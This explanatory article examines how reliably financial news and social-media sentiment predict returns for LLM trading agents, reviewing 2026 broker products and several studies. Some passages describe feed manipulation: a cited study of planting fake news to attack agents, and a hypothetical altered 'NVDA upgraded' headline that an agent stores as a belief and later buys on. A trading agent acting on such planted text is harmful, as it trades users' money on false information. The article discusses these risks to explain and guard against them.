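# How reliable are financial news and social-media sentiment as inputs to LLM trading agents?

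## What do LLM trading agents read, and how does text become a trade?

An LLM trading agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads market data and text and chooses, or helps to choose, trades. The text is mostly financial news, company announcements and social-media posts. Programs that predate language models also traded on news, but they counted positive and negative words or looked for fixed fields such as an earnings figure. A language model can process any sentence a person might write, so an agent can use more kinds of text but can also be misled in more ways.

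*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), traces the short history of LLM trading agents. Early systems such as FinMem paired one model with a layered memory, later ones copied the structure of a trading firm, and some agents now trade real money in public contests. Ordinary investors gained access in 2026, when several US brokers opened their accounts to agents.

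### Kinds of text

An item is a piece of text that an agent reads, such as a headline or a post. A feed delivers items to the agent and can be a paid newswire, a scraper (a program that copies web pages), a search tool or a social platform. Items differ widely in who takes responsibility for them.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Who checks it before publication | How it reaches an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
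| Regulatory filings, such as reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company and its lawyers | The company's lawyers and, for annual accounts, its auditor; the regulator reviews a selection, mostly afterwards | Free public database |
| Press-release wires (Business Wire, GlobeNewswire) | The company or its publicity agency, which pays for distribution | The wire checks who the customer is; the company answers for the content | Direct feed, or sites that repost releases |
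| Newswires (Reuters, Bloomberg, Dow Jones) | Reporters | Editors | Paid feed; later, public websites |
| Aggregators and contributor articles (Yahoo Finance, Seeking Alpha) | Other outlets, freelance contributors, sometimes software | Anything from an editor to nobody | Web search, free or cheap data services |
| Social posts (X, Reddit, Stocktwits) | Anyone with an account | Nobody | Scraper, the platform's own data service, or a vendor that turns posts into scores |

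One event usually produces several kinds of items. On 1 June 2026 the broker Interactive Brokers (2026) announced on its own site that clients could link their accounts to Claude. The release also went out on Business Wire, where Interactive Brokers praises its "uniquely sophisticated platform". In the trade press, Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* instead emphasizes the manual approval that every order still needed. An agent that collects all three has three items about the same event. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran into this problem when they built Agent Market Arena, a live contest for trading agents. They observed that existing contests fed agents the same event several times, sometimes in contradictory versions, so they had a small language model merge each day's items into one summary.

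### One headline, step by step

Suppose that Larkfield Motors, an invented maker of vans, puts out a release at 10:00 one morning: "Larkfield recalls 40,000 vans over brake fault."

The agent's collector, a small program that checks each feed for new items every few minutes, picks up the release at 10:04, along with two rewritten copies and a Reddit post. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of attacks on trading agents, the program usually copies or summarises such text without filtering it for accuracy, and may keep only the top few headlines for each stock each day.

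The next step is to match the article to the companies it affects. Software can search for a company's name or its ticker (the short symbol under which a stock trades), but an unrelated company may also be called Larkfield. The company with the most to lose could also be the brake supplier, which the headline doesn't mention. A language model can work this out from the whole article, but its wrong guesses are harder to notice than a failed word search.

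In the older arrangement, a model gives the item a sentiment score, a number from −1 to 1 for how bad or good it is for the company. The item here might score −0.6. Ordinary code then combines the score with price data by a fixed rule. If the rule weights the text at 0.4 and the recent price trend at 0.6, and the trend is +0.2, the combined signal is 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.12. A program set to sell only below −0.2 would do nothing.

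Many LLM trading agents have no such formula. The headline and the prices go into one prompt, and the model weighs them in whatever way it does. Wang and Saxena define this type of agent as a function π of two inputs, a market snapshot m (prices, trading volume and indicators that code computes from them) and a body of text x:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

The action is buy, sell or hold. The two prices are levels at which the position closes automatically, one to take a profit and the other to limit a loss. The definition doesn't set how much weight x gets relative to m, so a single alarming headline can outweigh a month of prices. For Larkfield, the agent might decide to sell 50 of its 100 shares and set a stop-loss at $37 on the rest. A program checks that the answer is correctly formatted and sends the order to a broker, who fills it at whatever price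 the market then offers.

An agent sometimes trades on a text days after reading it. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters an agent's feed on Day 1. The agent stores the belief that the outlook for Nvidia, the chip maker, is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. By then, the prompt may contain only the stored belief and not the headline.

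### One model call or a team

Wang and Saxena's own agent is about as simple as trading agents get, with 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. They chose this design because agents that make many calls take minutes to reach each decision, and they argue that the advantage of having the news has faded by then.

TradeAgent, one of the four designs that Qian and colleagues entered in their contest, uses a slower process that divides the work among language-model agents with different instructions. Separate analysts report on company fundamentals, sentiment, news and price charts. Researchers debate the reports, a trader turns the debate into a proposal, and a risk manager and a portfolio manager check the proposal before it goes out. HedgeFundAgent, another of the designs, models its analysts on well-known investors such as Benjamin Graham. InvestorAgent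 is a single agent with a memory of its past decisions. Qian and colleagues ran the designs on five models and found that the design affected the results more than the model did.

When a team of agents divides the work, the trader may receive only an analyst's account of a headline, so doubts about the source reach the trader only if the analyst includes them. But some designers hope the extra roles will catch false items.

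### Three clocks

Three times matter for every item. Publication time is when the item came out (10:00 for the Larkfield recall), arrival time is when the agent could first read it (10:04), and decision time is when the agent chose its trade (say, 10:05).

Suppose the share price was $40.00 just before the release, $38.80 at 10:05 and $38.60 at the close. Selling at 10:00 would have avoided a loss of $1.40 a share, but the agent, selling at 10:05, avoids only 20 cents. A historical test that has the agent selling at publication therefore overstates the avoided loss sevenfold. This is a simple case of look-ahead bias, in which a test uses information before it was available.

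The date printed on a news page may not be the date the news came out. A Stocktwits article by Shanthi M on Robinhood's results for the third quarter of 2025 carries the line "Updated Mar 05, 2026". Robinhood (2025) published those results on 5 November 2025, so an agent that relies on the updated date would treat four-month-old results as new. A single page can also give two slightly different times. A Taiwanese news site's copy of a translated press release from Interactive Brokers (2026) gives its publication time as 16:54 in the page's hidden data and 16:58 in the first line.

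Feeds also add delays. The builders of Agent Market Arena took unusual care to clean its feed, but two reviewers still found date errors in a sample of its daily summaries covering 20 days for stocks and 20 for cryptocurrencies. Most of these errors occurred because a current link led to an article that was one or two days old.

### Measuring whether the text helped

A share can fall because of bad news, because the whole market is falling, or both. To separate these effects, the abnormal return subtracts the return that the market's movement alone would predict from the stock's actual return. Larkfield fell 3.5% on the day of the recall. If the market fell 1% that day, and Larkfield usually moves 1.2 times as far as the market, the predicted fall is 1.2%. The abnormal return is then −3.5% + 1.2% = −2.3%.

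The multiplier of 1.2 is the share's beta. A portfolio also has a beta, which determines its market exposure, the part of its return that comes from moves in the whole market. In a month when the market gains 5%, an agent whose portfolio has a beta of 0.8 gains 4% from market exposure alone. If it made 4.5%, only the remaining half a percentage point could have come from its news-reading, or from luck.

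Researchers often score many stocks at once and use rank correlation to measure how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the later returns. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Suppose an agent ranks five stocks from best news to worst as A, B, C, D, E, and the order of the next day's returns, from best to worst, is B, A, D, C, E. Four stocks are one place out. With d for each stock's difference in rank and n for the number of stocks, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five stocks, a random ordering scores at least 0.8 about one time in fifteen, so researchers need large samples to tell skill from luck.

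The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what safe government bills pay), divided by the standard deviation of the returns (how much they vary). Both are usually expressed per year. A strategy that earns 10% a year when bills pay 4%, and whose returns have a standard deviation of 12%, has a ratio of (10 − 4)/12 = 0.5.

Short tests can produce far larger numbers. Over the two months that Qian and colleagues report, buying and holding Tesla shares returned 46.88%, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.00. InvestorAgent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, returned less, 40.83%, but with lower volatility. Its Sharpe ratio was therefore higher, at 6.47, which Qian and colleagues count as outperformance. The same agent on Google's Gemini-2.0-flash had a ratio of 1.60. Both the agent and the passive investor benefited from Tesla's rise. A yearly Sharpe ratio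 estimated from two months of data also has a chance error of roughly 2.5 either way. The error in the gap between two portfolios that move together is smaller, but a gap of half a point on one stock is still weak evidence that the agent gained anything from the news.

### What brokers offer in 2026

Agent Market Arena uses live prices and news but simulated portfolios, and Wang and Saxena built an agent so they could attack it. The brokers' products use the same idea to trade customers' money.

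Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading as a beta on 27 May, for shares only at first. Customers connect an agent of their choice through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. The agent can view all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a separate one. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample request to study "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" for a stock, and warns that an agent told to act without approval can do so. Robinhood does not supervise or audit these outside agents, according to its *Put institutional power to work*, so the customer and the AI provider choose the feeds.

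Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Neither figure measures how many trades were based on news. On the same day, the company announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its app. Users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. They can also subscribe to extra feeds for their agents, including an $8-a-month feed that tracks social-media discussion of thousands of US stocks.

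Interactive Brokers removed human approval in stages. In June it linked accounts to Claude, which could draft orders for the client to confirm. ChatGPT and Grok followed within the month, and on 28 July Interactive Brokers (2026) opened accounts to nearly any tool that supports MCP. On 21 October, Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced Autonomous Trading. Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that connected models can now follow market developments and submit orders without approval of each one. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* lists the restrictions. A client must first make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks in the mode that requires approval. After that, the agent can trade only with cash the client has moved into a separate partition, and it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks.

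Public.com's agents instead carry out a plan that the customer writes in plain language, with a trigger such as a price move, a market event or a date. The company began to roll them out on 31 March, according to LiquidityFinder's *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management*. Public says its agents do not recommend trades. News has less opportunity to influence such an agent, although a plan triggered by a "market event" still requires some way to confirm that the event happened.

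Tools that only advise are older. In December 2024 Interactive Brokers (2024) added AI-written news summaries for clients, and a false item in a summary can move money only if a person believes it and acts on it. An approval button gives the same protection only if the customer checks the news behind the order as well as the order itself. It is not yet settled in law who is responsible for the result. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

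The text has three faults as a basis for trading, whichever product delivers it. It is noisy, because most items carry little information about the next price move. Much of it is stale, because the price has already moved by the time the agent reads it. It is also open to manipulation, because anyone who can post to a feed can plant a false item to change an agent's decision.

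## How much does financial news say about future prices?

After a trader reads a news item, the price usually moves too little to cover the cost of the trade, if it moves at all. Across thousands of items, however, the text is weakly related to the next price move, and researchers have measured this relation well enough to estimate what it is worth.

### Why most items carry no signal

Many news items are hard to tie to one company or repeat earlier news. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, began with 3.13 million US news items that the data vendor Refinitiv published between 2010 and January 2026. Only 63% of them concerned a single firm. Kirtac then removed every item that closely resembled an earlier one about the same firm from the previous five trading days. This step cut the single-firm items by 43% and left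 just over a third of the original total.

A new and relevant item may still not surprise investors. A share price already reflects what investors expect, so it moves on the difference between the news and the expectation. If Larkfield Motors, the invented van maker, reports a 20% rise in profit when investors had expected 25%, its share price will probably fall even though the headline is positive. An agent that reads only the headline cannot know that investors expected more.

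Companies also write much of the news about themselves. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, collected 159,137 headlines about US companies, of which 67.5% were press releases. GPT-4 scored each headline as bad (−1), unclear (0) or good (1), and the average was 0.31. The sample excludes headlines that only report a past price move.

Finally, prices move for reasons that don't appear in news about the company, such as a change in interest rates, trouble at a competitor, or a large fund selling shares to repay clients who want their money back. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, gathered overnight articles on 100 heavily traded US stocks through most of 2024. On an average day, 30 of the stocks had no articles, but their prices still moved.

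### What a correlation of 0.02 means

The more careful tests find that sentiment scores have a rank correlation of about 0.02 with the next day's returns. A score with that correlation explains 0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.04%, of the variation in how returns are ranked. If scores and returns both follow a bell curve, the score predicts the direction of the return correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.02)/π, or about 50.6% of the time.

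A signal this weak is hard to detect. Even a worthless score will show some correlation with returns by chance, typically about 1/√n (the standard error) in a sample of n independent observations. Researchers usually require a result at least two standard errors from zero. For a correlation of 0.02, that means 2/√n = 0.02, so n = 10,000.

An agent that trades one stock once a day makes about 250 decisions a year and would need 40 years to detect the signal. In Agent Market Arena, a live contest built by Qian and colleagues, each agent makes one decision a day on each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The contest's first two months contain about 42 trading days per stock, which gives a standard error of 0.15, more than seven times the size of the signal. An earlier live contest, DeepFund, covered 24 days.

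Studying more stocks adds evidence, but not in proportion to the number of stocks, because stocks rise and fall together. Chen and Wang collected 808,800 predictions from their models but based their main conclusions on 241 daily portfolio returns, since all predictions for a given day are affected by the same market movements.

The same square root that makes a weak signal hard to detect can make it valuable. Fund managers use a rule of thumb known as the fundamental law of active management. For a portfolio without market exposure, it estimates the yearly Sharpe ratio as

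Sharpe ratio ≈ correlation × √(number of independent bets a year).

With 250 bets, a correlation of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.32, which is poor. With 10,000 bets, or 40 a day, it gives 2.0, which is better than most funds achieve. The ratio rises because the errors largely cancel across many bets, even though each bet is still close to a coin toss.

Every bet incurs trading costs, so they do not cancel out. If a stock's own daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a score one standard deviation above average predicts an extra return of 0.02 × 1.5% = 0.03%, or 3 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). If buying and selling cost 5 basis points each, the trade loses money on average even though the signal is real. Trades are profitable on average only when the score is unusually strong, trading is unusually cheap or the stock is volatile.

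### GPT-4 as a reader of headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the best-known test of whether a language model can find this signal. They gave GPT-4 one headline at a time and asked whether it was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The headlines covered 4,123 companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the outcomes. They also filtered the headlines far more thoroughly than most agents do, keeping only those that a commercial database rated as fully about the company and dropping any that resembled a report from the previous 90 days.

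GPT-4 could identify consequences that simpler tools missed. In December 2023, the insurer Cigna called off its attempt to buy a rival, Humana, and said it would buy back its own shares. The database's sentiment tool rated the headline as good for Humana, with a score of 0.65. GPT-4 rated it as bad, on the grounds that Humana's shareholders had lost the premium a buyer would have paid.

To turn scores into trades, Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated a portfolio that bought every stock with good news and sold short every stock with bad news. Most headlines came out overnight. For these, they measured two returns separately:

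- **The first reaction**, from the previous close to the next opening price. Here the portfolio would have gained 3.06% a day on average, with a gain on 93% of days. Nobody could earn this by reading the news, because the price had already moved when the market opened.
- **The later drift**, from the opening price to the close. Here it gained 0.34% a day, with a gain on 58% of days. A trader could in principle have earned this.

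GPT-4 therefore understood the headlines very well, but the market had already acted on about nine-tenths of what it understood. The drift is still statistically significant, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 6.8 in a regression on 129,760 individual headlines. Dividing by the square root of the number of headlines gives a correlation of roughly 0.02, perhaps a little more. This also fits the fundamental law. The sample contained about 40,000 company-day combinations per year, and if all were independent bets, a correlation of 0.02 would predict a Sharpe ratio of 4. The actual ratio was 2.97 before costs.

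Trading costs determine whether the simulated portfolio makes a profit. Before costs, it gained about 700% over the whole period. At a cost of 5 basis points for each purchase and later sale, it gained a little over 300%, and at 10 basis points a little over 100%. At 20 basis points it lost money, because it replaced nearly all its holdings each day. This daily turnover was about 190% of its capital, so costs took 1.9 × 20 = 38 basis points a day from a gain of 34 basis points. Adjusting only a quarter of the portfolio each day cut turnover to 46% and hardly changed the Sharpe ratio at a cost of 10 basis points (1.34, against 1.29).

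The drift also shrank. The strategy's Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 from January to May 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that language models caused the decline, because as more investors use them to interpret news, the initial price reaction becomes more accurate and leaves less drift to profit from. They call the evidence suggestive and accept that market conditions could have contributed.

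That explanation is uncertain for two reasons. The first and last periods are short, with chance errors of roughly 2 and 1.5 in their Sharpe ratios, so the decline is only about twice what chance would typically produce. The largest drop, from late 2021 to 2022, also came mostly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, although Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that asset managers' use of generative AI rose sharply during that year. Whatever the cause, the recent figure matters most to anyone building an agent. If the returns were as variable as before, a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 corresponds to about 14 basis points a day, and trading costs of 10 basis points per round trip would take 19 basis points a day.

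### Newer models and more reasoning

A more capable model, or one that reasons for longer, might extract more information from the same text. Chen and Wang tested the effect of longer reasoning with DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model ranked the same 100 stocks by expected return over the next five trading days. A simulated portfolio held the top ten long and the bottom ten short, at a cost of 10 basis points per trade.

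The models worked from three kinds of input: purely numerical data, such as past returns and trading volume; full news articles that identified the companies; and the same articles with names, tickers and dates masked. The masking was meant to make it harder for a model to recognise an event and recall what followed. Every model ran with reasoning off (or at the minimum Gemini allows) and again with low reasoning.

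Of the 18 resulting portfolios, 13 lost money on average after costs, and the best annual return was 2.16%. Masking the names made little difference, at most 2 basis points a day. News did not clearly beat numerical data. Without added reasoning, the news portfolios did at least as well as the numerical ones for all three models, but with low reasoning they did so only for Gemini. These results are weak even though the models may have had an unfair advantage, since GPT-5.6 Luna's training cutoff is in 2026, after the 2024 test year.

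Chen and Wang could not establish a gain from more reasoning in any of the nine comparisons. When they repeated the test three times on a smaller set of 48 dates, low reasoning cut DeepSeek's return on masked news by 9 basis points a day (95% interval 1.8 to 16.2). The extra reasoning changed which stocks the models chose but did not make the choices better. The choices also varied by chance. When Chen and Wang sent identical requests to GPT and Gemini, no two runs picked exactly the same 20 stocks on any date.

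Even with 100 stocks over a full year, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Chen and Wang calculate that it could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 19 basis points a day, depending on the model and input. That is roughly 16% to 48% a year, far more than any realistic benefit from reading the news more carefully.

### How much of an agent's return comes from the market?

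These experiments used fixed rules to turn scores into portfolios. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested models that managed the portfolio themselves. Wang gave six models from four companies simulated accounts of $100,000 and had them trade 56 large US stocks in three periods: the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, an agent received prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per stock, and its orders filled at the next opening price. There were 91 runs.

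Wang then split each run's return into the part that came from broad exposures and the part that was left over, using the regression

return − safe rate = α + β₁(market) + β₂(size) + β₃(growth) + β₄(momentum) + error.

The market term is the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus the safe rate. The other three terms measure how small companies, growth companies and recent winners did relative to other stocks, and each has its own beta. Alpha (α) is the return that none of the four terms explains, so it would include any return from skill at reading news.

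Some of the averages show why this step matters:

| Model and period | Return | S&P 500 fund | Market beta | Alpha per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 2022 | −3.7% | −18.6% | 0.29 | −3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2022 | −8.4% | −18.6% | 0.46 | −8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2020 | +25.4% | +17.2% | 0.34 | +3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2026 | +7.2% | +12.1% | 0.59 | −1.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 15 percentage points less than the market in 2022, but it kept most of its money in cash. Its beta of 0.29 implies a loss of about 5% from the market's fall alone, and its alpha was negative after adjusting for all four exposures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the market in 2020 by favouring growth stocks, which did well that year.

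None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, the four exposures made up 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted at their absolute size. Wang also replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile among these random versions on average, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill.

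The average over all runs is stronger evidence than any single run. One run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent would need a true alpha of about 14% for a year of trading to distinguish it from zero. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the gap between the best and worst models was 8.7 points, so a leaderboard based on one run per model would mostly reflect chance.

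Wang scored each stock's recent headlines using a list of positive and negative financial words, and included the score in the trading agents' prompts. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with high scores, but the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days, which is indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna's own scores for the headlines predicted returns better. Their correlation with the next day's return was 0.021, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Wang matched headlines to prices by publication time; matching them by date would have inflated the correlation to 0.050. So a language model's scores also predict returns among the largest US companies, about as well as Lopez-Lira and Tang's data imply. The signal was just as hard to profit from, because the top-ranked stocks changed so often that a cost of 2.7 basis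 points on each purchase and each sale would have cancelled the gain.

### What happens when agents lose the news

The most direct way to measure the value of news is to compare an agent's results with and without it. Qian and colleagues' live contest does not allow this comparison as it stands, because every agent receives the same daily summary. In a replay of past markets, researchers can run the same agent once with headlines and once without.

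Wang ran trading agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash with and without headlines, in 18 matched pairs of runs. Without headlines, the agents' returns were 0.3 points lower on average, with an interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher. When Wang gave each stock the headlines of a different company, returns were 2.2 points lower, again with an interval that included zero. The agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but those decisions were no better than the ones they made with no news or the wrong news.

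The agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines. The content of the news cannot explain this difference, because the loss was not measurably larger when the agents saw another company's headlines instead. Bad news also did not prompt the agents to sell. They sold 31.4% of the holdings that had just had a bad headline, and 31.2% when Wang hid those headlines.

Other removal tests found effects in opposite directions. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents traded options, contracts whose value depends on a share's price. Removing the news lowered their returns by 0.31 points, which was far from statistically significant. But removing other inputs had no significant effect on returns either, even when it made the agents almost stop trading, so the test was too noisy to support a firm conclusion. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) removed one specialist at a time from a team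 of agents. Without the news specialist, the Sharpe ratio rose by between 0.12 and 0.29, and the increase was significant for three of the five portfolio sizes. The ratio also rose without the specialist in economic conditions, which may mean that the team had too many specialists.

*StockBench* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that news helps. Its agents earned less without the news, and less again without company fundamentals as well. Returns fell more for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B than for Kimi-K2, a Chinese model whose returns held up fairly well when only the news was removed. The test covered only the few months after the models' training cutoffs, so the agents could not rely on memorized outcomes, but the sample is small. Two runs can also easily differ by chance, as the 5.2-point gap between Wang's identical agents shows.

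Wang's null result does not rule out a gain that many investors would want, since its interval includes gains from news of up to 3.4 points over about a year. The result also applies to weekly trading in the largest companies, where news adds the least.

### Where news does help

Small companies are the best-supported exception. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, a good headline rather than a bad one predicted a return 17 basis points higher from open to close for most stocks, and 98 basis points higher for the smallest companies. Fewer professionals follow these companies, so prices take longer to adjust. Their shares are also expensive to trade and hard to sell short, which is partly why the effect persists. Larger companies showed the effect too, as the strategy still gained over 300% before costs when it excluded small companies and shares priced at $5 or less.

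Price drift also depends on the type of news. After earnings reports, Lopez-Lira and Tang found a large initial price reaction but no measurable drift by the close. After reports that a company's executives or directors had traded its shares, prices drifted 26 basis points in the direction GPT-4 had predicted. These reports need more interpretation than an earnings figure, and GPT-4 outperformed the older GPT-3.5 on them by an unusually large margin.

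Earnings surprises may still predict returns over a longer period. Economists have long known that prices keep drifting for weeks after an unexpectedly good or bad result. Wang found a small effect of this kind, with stocks gaining 0.34% relative to the market in the five days after good earnings news. This was one of two significant results among 22 combinations of news type and direction, about as many as chance would produce. To trade on the drift, an agent needs to know what investors expected as well as the headline.

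Trading quickly offers the largest potential gain, because the first price reaction is much larger than the drift that follows. Wang studied earnings and guidance headlines released while the regular market was closed, and for the ten stocks with the most such news in 2026, measured a move of 1.64% in the direction of the headlines. Of that move, 0.68 percentage points came within about an hour. Reading time need not be an obstacle, since Kirtac's version of LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta, took about a ninth of a second per article. The agent would also need a feed that delivers within seconds and a broker that accepts orders at night.

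Kirtac reports the strongest recent results in favour of news. A model trained to predict returns from articles ranked stocks each day from June 2024 to January 2026. A portfolio that bought the top fifth and shorted the bottom fifth had a Sharpe ratio of 2.85 after costs of 5 basis points per trade. The ratio was 0.92 with free news and price data. The signal was stronger in stocks that trade less.

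Some of Kirtac's results are hard to believe. Kirtac reports that the model predicted the direction of three-day returns with 78.7% accuracy, which by the bell-curve formula above requires a correlation of nearly 0.8. Kirtac's own regression on next-day returns explains 5.2% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23 and an accuracy of about 57%. Even that correlation is about ten times as large as those in the other studies. The timing rule could explain the high figures. News released before the market opens counts towards that day's return, and if the return is measured from the previous close, as daily returns usually are, it includes an overnight reaction that no reader could have traded on.

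Kirtac's portfolio and Lopez-Lira and Tang's have an advantage over most LLM trading agents because they spread their money over many small bets. Wang's agents could hold at most ten stocks and traded once a week, so they made at most about 520 bets a year. Even with a correlation of 0.02 between forecasts and returns and no trading costs, the fundamental law of active management gives such an agent a Sharpe ratio of about 0.46. It would take 19 years of trading to distinguish that performance from luck.

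## Is social-media sentiment a usable signal?

Sentiment in posts on X, Reddit and Stocktwits has sometimes predicted returns, but less reliably than news. The relationship differs between platforms, and on one well-known forum it disappeared after 2021. Enthusiasm can also precede a fall in prices, and bots can shift a platform's average sentiment.

### How posts differ from news

The most obvious difference is the language. Kmak, Chmurzyński and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment*, collected about seven million posts from WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, between January and March 2021, when its users drove up the shares of GameStop, a video-game retailer that several funds had bet against. The rocket emoji, which means a price will soar, appeared 1.4 million times. "Diamond hands" means holding a share through losses,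 and "apes" are the forum's own members. Irony also makes posts harder to interpret, and a furious post about the funds may come from someone about to buy.

Social-media users also post mostly about shares they own or want to own, and an owner profits if a post persuades others to buy. *Evaluating the effectiveness of fine-tuning in financial NLP* (D'Amico, Maurino and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 2,123 Reddit posts about ten stocks, labelled by two experts. Of these posts, 54% expressed or encouraged an intention to buy and only 9.5% an intention to sell. An agent that treats any average sentiment score above zero as good news would get a positive signal almost all the time, so it needs to compare a stock's score with that stock's usual level.

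Users also repeat one another. If a thousand posts contain the same slogan, their text alone doesn't show whether the users reached that opinion independently or copied it from a single source.

Finally, people post because a price has moved. Kmak and colleagues ran Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of another. For GameStop, daily price changes helped to predict the number of comments (p = 0.04), and comments helped to predict price changes (p = 0.02). For the cinema chain AMC, the evidence that price changes helped to predict comments (p = 0.0007) was much stronger than the evidence for the reverse (p = 0.08). These results come from three extraordinary months, but they suggest that a surge of posts is often partly a reaction to price changes.

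### Can a model tell what a post means?

Sentiment labels can be tested for whether they match a knowledgeable person's reading of a post and, separately, for whether they predict returns. Developers often report agreement with human readers as though it showed that the labels predict returns.

In the first test, D'Amico and colleagues had their models sort each post into "buy", "sell" or "other", according to what its writer intended or recommended. These labels differ from sentiment because a user can praise a company without buying its shares. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of posts labelled "buy" that were correctly labelled) with recall (the share of real "buy" posts that the model found).

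Google's Gemma-3-27B, the best of 23 language models tested without training on the task, scored 0.68. BERT-base, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.74 after training on labelled posts. FinGPT, a model built for financial sentiment, scored 0.02 because it labelled nearly every post "sell".

Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) raised the average score of 20 language models by 15 points, though seven of them got slightly worse. The best model, Mistral-7B, rose from 0.51 to 0.86 and reached 86% accuracy. The two experts had agreed on 87% of posts before discussing their differences, so there was little room left to improve.

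The errors differ in how much harm they could do to a trader:

| Error | Zephyr-7B before fine-tuning | Zephyr-7B after | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy" read as "sell" | 277 | 14 | 16 |
| "Sell" read as "buy" | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| "Buy" read as "other" | 847 | 132 | 105 |
| "Sell" read as "other" | 24 | 36 | 41 |
| "Other" read as "buy" | 9 | 123 | 106 |
| "Other" read as "sell" | 469 | 26 | 20 |

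Fine-tuning nearly eliminated reversals, the most dangerous kind of error, but it made Zephyr-7B more likely to treat general optimism as a recommendation to buy. About three-quarters of Mistral-7B's remaining errors involved vague or implicit language, and most of the others involved memes and irony. The model also made errors on sequences such as selling one stock to buy another, sometimes taking the first verb as the author's intention.

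Many of these errors cancel when an agent averages hundreds of posts, but not when it reads only a handful. Mistral-7B wrongly labelled 114 posts as "buy" and missed 121 real ones, so its total count of "buy" posts was only seven too low.

A live feed would be harder to classify because it would include the kinds of posts the experts discarded. They removed nearly 900 of 3,000 candidate posts, including duplicates, posts by bots and posts too ambiguous to classify. But all 23 language models were open models released by 2025, and larger current models may need less training.

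### When better reading doesn't help

If misread slang were the main obstacle to profit, a model that can interpret slang should predict returns much better than one that can't. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (Kilian and Kleffmann, 2026) makes this comparison on 623,360 WallStreetBets posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia from November 2020 to May 2022. It uses VADER, a program that scores text with a word list and simple rules, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gave each post or comment separate scores for sentiment, bullishness (whether the author expects or wants the price to rise), sarcasm and relevance to the stock.

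Kilian and Kleffmann then used the AUC to measure how well each day's average score separated days before a rise from days before a fall. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen day before a rise has a higher score than a randomly chosen day before a fall, so 0.5 is no better than chance. VADER's AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.57 across the stocks and weighting schemes, and those for Gemini's bullishness scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.52. With at most about 400 trading days per stock, chance alone typically shifts an AUC by 0.03 or more, so none of these results is strong evidence that sentiment predicts price moves.

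They also combined Gemini's scores into an index. Each entry contributes

(sentiment + bullishness) × relevance × (1 − sarcasm) × ln(1 + Reddit score),

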